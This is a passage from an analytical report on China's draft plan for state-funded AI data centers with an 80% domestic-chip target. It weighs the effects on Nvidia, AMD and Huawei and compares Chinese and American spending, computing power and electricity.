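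The $5.9 billion is an upper bound on what Nvidia and AMD could sell to these data centers. The state would provide most of the money, and regulators reportedly already bar foreign AI chips from new state-funded sites. If that rule covers the whole country and stays in force, the two companies would sell nothing to the plan's data centers, with or without an 80% target. Even without that rule, they would need American licences, and other foreign suppliers could take part of the 20%.

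The plan's effect on the two companies therefore depends on what they could have sold without it. The table assumes that China would have built the same data centers anyway and spent $29.5 billion a year on AI chips for them.

| Rule on foreign AI chips | Foreign sales a year without the 80% target | Foreign sales a year with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-funded sites bar them, and the bar stays | None | None | None |
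| The 20% allowance replaces the bar | None | Up to $5.9 billion | Gain of up to $5.9 billion |
| No bar, and foreign suppliers would have kept 38% | $11.2 billion | $5.9 billion | Loss of $5.3 billion |

The 38% in the last row is roughly the foreign share of AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026. The first row fits the reported rules best, and if it is right, Nvidia and AMD would lose no sales because of the plan.

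Bloomberg's June 9 article reported that shares in two Chinese data center companies jumped, but it gave no figures for Nvidia or AMD. A large fall in Nvidia's shares would have been hard to justify, since the company had almost no official AI chip sales left to lose in China.

### Private customers and chips abroad

China's internet companies matter more to Nvidia than the plan's data centers do. Reuters' sources say Tencent may move half of its planned 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic chips. That would cost Nvidia about $2.2 billion in sales that year, more than a third of the maximum that all foreign suppliers combined could sell to the plan's sites.

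Some of this business doesn't appear in Nvidia's Chinese revenue. When a data center company in Malaysia buys Nvidia servers and rents them to ByteDance, the sale takes place outside China. So do sales of chips that smugglers later carry into the country. Even at $10,000 each, the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in China for the first half of 2026 would have cost $6.8 billion, though Nvidia had probably sold some of them earlier.

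The US rule of November 2026 restricts rentals abroad, but the draft plan does not. Lawmakers are also pressing Nvidia about these rentals, and Huang is due to appear before Congress over the rental company Megaspeed.

Nvidia may not lose much revenue even if Chinese companies rent less, because the data center owners can find other tenants. Kress told a UBS conference on December 1 that demand still exceeded supply despite the new export controls and that "everything is completely still intact," according to EconoTimes. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, sounded more worried in November, saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By then the board had set up a committee to oversee export controls and trade risks, Technopolis News reports.

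### Developers who leave CUDA

Rented Nvidia chips also keep Chinese engineers working with CUDA. An engineer training a model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia writes the same code as one in California. If that work moves to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, the engineer has to learn Huawei's tools, and the resulting code helps the next Huawei customer.

The draft plan would add to this pressure by creating many sites where CUDA programs don't run. A software company that wants to sell to Chinese hospitals or city governments would have to support domestic chips first, and might not bother with a CUDA version. Switching back to Nvidia would then take time and money, even if both governments allowed the sale.

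So far, leading Chinese developers have moved more of their inference than their training to domestic chips. But a company that runs its models on Huawei chips has already done some of the adaptation work, which makes it easier to move training later, once the chips are good enough.

The effect could spread beyond China because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. If DeepSeek releases a model with code tuned for Huawei chips, a data center in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur can use that code too. Nvidia would then face a competitor whose software already worked with popular models.

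### Huawei's sales abroad

Huawei is exploring markets for its AI chips in Malaysia and Egypt, and it leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. Huawei's leaders want its Ascend chips to run every AI model, in China and elsewhere.

An episode in Malaysia shows how far Huawei had to go in foreign markets. In May 2025, a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips there. The US government had warned that month that using certain Ascend chips might break American export rules. Foreign buyers that also depend on Nvidia have good reason to take such a warning seriously.

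Supply is an even tighter limit. Huawei can't meet demand at home, and The Straits Times reports that it recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage. If Huawei exported a tenth of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, at its average price of about $8,000, it would bring in $1.2 billion, about a day's revenue for Nvidia's data center business.

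A few thousand chips could still matter in a country that is building its first national AI data center. The customer would probably buy Huawei's network equipment and cloud software along with the chips, and train its engineers to use both. Nvidia would then find it harder to win the next order, even with a faster chip.

### How AMD's position differs

AMD is much smaller than Nvidia, so modest Chinese orders matter more to it. Its $390 million in MI308 sales in late 2025 made up nearly 4% of its revenue for the quarter, about twice the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from licensed sales to China in its best quarter of 2026. If the two companies split the $5.9 billion according to their recent shares of Chinese shipments, AMD would get about $600 million a year, just under 2% of its 2025 revenue. Nvidia's part would be about 1.5% of its own.

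AMD has less to lose from the move away from CUDA, since CUDA is Nvidia's advantage. Code that runs on several types of chip could help AMD, which also has to persuade developers to leave CUDA. But AMD will gain little in China if buyers there replace CUDA with Huawei's system, and they may not buy foreign chips anyway.

The broader meaning of "80% domestic" could hurt AMD more. China provided 24% of AMD's revenue in 2024, mostly from products other than AI chips, such as processors for PCs and servers. AI data centers also need ordinary processors, and Chinese suppliers could take those orders if officials apply the 80% target to all equipment. One of these suppliers, Hygon, makes processors derived from a design that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016.

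### A small loss or a lasting competitor?

As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, losing a Chinese order costs it very little. The factory time and memory can go into chips for other customers, who don't have to wait for two governments' permission. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% in the year to January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70%. That implies sales of about $740 billion, of which $5.9 billion would be less than 1%.

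This reasoning holds only as long as the shortage lasts. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. If American customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still have to pay for much of that supply, and a large second market would become valuable. Morgan Stanley estimates that China's AI computing market could reach 646 billion yuan (about $95 billion) by 2030, which is 16 times the yearly foreign allowance in the draft plan.

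Huang has long argued that leaving this market to Chinese companies also creates a rival, and the plan gives his argument some support. If chips take half the budget, Chinese suppliers would receive about $23.6 billion a year, twice what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. Orders on that scale would let Huawei and its suppliers invest in new factories without worrying that customers would return to Nvidia.

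Huawei was already short of chips to sell, so a few more years of orders alone will not make it a strong exporter. The draft plan is therefore likely to have little effect on Nvidia's sales until about 2028. After that, if Chinese factories can supply more than China needs, Nvidia could lose customers in countries where it now has almost no Chinese competition. Much of that loss would result from the wider exclusion of American chips from China, which began before the plan and also applies to customers outside it.

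## Would the plan close the computing gap with the United States?

The draft plan is too small to close the gap. Beijing reportedly aims to "surpass the US" in AI, but the plan's five-year budget would buy less than a third of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than this would suggest.

### Spending

The draft plan averages about $59 billion a year over five years. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five American technology companies could spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the plan's entire five-year budget in about 130 days. Trivium China calls the sum "peanuts" and thinks China will have to spend far more to spread AI through its economy.

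The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses and the big cloud companies build data centers worldwide. But even if only half of the $828 billion went into AI data centers in the United States, that would be seven times the plan's yearly budget.

The plan also leaves out spending by private Chinese companies. Tencent alone would spend about $48 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. The NDRC cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan for all computing networks, which gives a fairer Chinese total of about $118 billion a year, or 14% of the American figure.

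State money may matter more than its amount suggests if it attracts other investors. Charlie Dai of Forrester told Bloomberg that making the network a national strategy ensures "capital mobilisation". If the whole 2 trillion yuan served as owners' capital and covered 20% of each project, with banks lending the rest, total investment would reach 10 trillion yuan, or $295 billion a year. That is over a third of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. This estimate is a generous upper limit, because the 2 trillion yuan may already include some of the bank loans that Bloomberg's sources mentioned.

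The plan's budget could already buy more chips than Huawei makes, so tripling the budget would not triple the computing power until Chinese factories expanded.

The gap could narrow if American spending fell. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* reports that combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 24% from a year earlier at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. A state-funded plan depends less on shareholders' willingness to wait for returns. Still, the American total would have to fall by about 86% to match China's $118 billion, and Platformonomics considers $1 trillion in spending plausible for the four companies in 2027.

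### What the money buys

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares two hypothetical 400-megawatt data centers over three years. The Chinese one uses Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and the American one uses Nvidia's NVL72.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| AI hardware | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Electricity | $0.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
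| Staff | $0.03 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Total | $6.9 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Usable computing power | 128,000 PFLOPS | 248,000 PFLOPS |

The Chinese data center costs a third less, but the American one provides about 30% more computing per dollar. Huawei's systems use so much power that the Chinese site can run only 520 of them, against 2,154 of Nvidia's. ChinaTalk assumes that memory speed limits both systems, which favors Huawei. If both ran at their theoretical 16-bit speeds, the American advantage would be about 66%.

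For newer chips, Epoch AI assumes prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. China's cost disadvantage is therefore much smaller in the part of inference that depends on memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI also estimates the cost of real sites. It measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same theoretical speed. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. SpaceXAI's Memphis site has 1.1 million and cost $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

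This 2.5-fold difference is weaker evidence about costs than it looks, because Epoch AI seems to have applied the same cost per megawatt in both countries, without allowing for cheaper construction in China. Both estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment, as does the one in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* for an $8.4 billion site that ByteDance may be using. If Epoch AI did apply the same cost, the difference reflects only the extra power that Huawei's chips need.

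ChinaTalk's figures for construction and hardware imply a lower cost in China, about $42,000 per H100-equivalent. At $42,000 to $79,000 each, the draft plan's $295 billion would buy 3.7 million to 7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Newer Huawei chips should let the plan buy more computing power for the same money, but Nvidia's chips are improving too.

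### Each country's share

The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI bases these shares on customs records and includes chips that China makes itself. Other estimates of China's share are slightly higher.

| Estimate | United States | China | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Where AI chips have ended up since 2022 |
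| Europe 2031, from Epoch AI data | – | About 11% | Electrical power of AI chips, by owner |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Performance of known GPU clusters |

The table's 15% and 10% figures for China's share come from different methods, so they do not show a decline. Researchers may also miss Chinese clusters. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat Chinese figures of this kind as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. The 11% in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* probably overstates China's share of computing, since less efficient chips use more power for the same computing.

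Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

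The median implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give China about 12%. With the highest smuggling estimate, its share would be about 17%. Neither share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The American share of the same world total would be about 12 million. Colossus 2 alone has more than half as much computing power as all of China had at the end of 2025. That concentration matters for training, which works best when the chips are in one place. Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

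The gap will probably widen for the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese companies can supply to Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output, unless it finds more foreign memory or makes more chips that don't need HBM.

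In the long term, Huawei plans to make up for its larger transistors with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

China could narrow the gap faster by importing chips. Three million H200s would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Beijing has chosen to admit far fewer, and the draft plan's 80% target also favors domestic chips. On chip imports, the aim of self-reliance conflicts with that of overtaking the United States, at least this decade.

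### Why Chinese EFLOPS totals mislead

Chinese officials publish a national total in EFLOPS, while the American estimates come from researchers who count chips. Comparing them can produce errors of more than tenfold, mainly because a chip's measured speed depends on numerical precision. An H100 does about 0.07 PFLOPS with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1 PFLOPS at 16 bits and 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits.

*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives China's national computing target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS at 32 bits. That equals about 4.5 million H100s, but only 300,000 if the figure is mistakenly read as 16-bit. The target also covered ordinary servers, so neither number measures China's AI computing power.

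China's official figure for intelligent computing capacity in June 2026, 2,185 EFLOPS at 16 bits, equals about 2.2 million H100s. That is close to the 2 million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. The match is encouraging but partly coincidence, because the dates differ and officials count installed capacity, sometimes after a delay, while Epoch AI counts chips.

On the same basis, the American total of 12 million H100-equivalents is about 12,000 EFLOPS. The United States already has more AI computing power than the 9,800 EFLOPS that MIIT wants China to have by 2030, if that target is also measured at 16 bits. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's installed total only doubled each year while China's grew by the roughly 40% a year that MIIT's target requires, China's share would halve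 in two years.

### Electricity

China has a clear lead in electricity. It has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly two and a half times the American total, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024, according to *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centers will need.

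Most of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated power. If the plants added in 2024 averaged 20% of their rated power, they would supply about 74 gigawatts. China would need roughly a third of that, or about 25 gigawatts before cooling, to match the estimated American computing total with chips as inefficient as Horinger's. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 at Colossus 2.

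Cheap power does little to lower the overall cost, since electricity makes up only about 5% of the Chinese total in ChinaTalk's comparison. It mainly helps China run many inefficient chips and connect new sites quickly. *The Mirror Scarcity* suggests that a Chinese company could build a 100-megawatt site in Ulanqab within a year, while some American projects wait eight years for a grid connection.

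So far, this advantage is hard to see in the largest projects. Huawei's buildings at Horinger each took about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, perhaps partly because chips were scarce. The first large cluster at Colossus 2 started running within about eight months of the owner clearing land next to an existing building. The owner avoided waiting for grid power by installing gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

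### How much does computing power matter for models?

Chinese AI companies have challenged their American rivals even though the United States has about six times as much computing power as China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes this to their ability to develop competitive models at much lower cost.

One way they do this is distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Distillation saves a follower much of the cost of discovering what works, but is less useful to a company trying to take the lead.

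Better methods can also replace some computing power. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful selection of training data. The Chinese company Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times that size.

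But Z.AI has fallen behind schedule with a larger model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who blame this partly on better American safeguards against distillation. New US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, has been short of computing power for some time. In July, it stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it could not keep up with demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In November, it dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia after Washington announced the new rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot expects the time between major releases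 to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

A delay like that could quickly put Moonshot further behind. If a new model starts three months behind the best American one and American models improve steadily, it will be nine months behind when its successor arrives six months later, or fifteen months behind if the successor takes a year. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

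The draft plan would not directly replace the chips Moonshot stands to lose, because Chinese chips are still unproven in the largest training runs. It could help indirectly if Moonshot served its users from the new data centers and reserved any remaining Nvidia chips for training.
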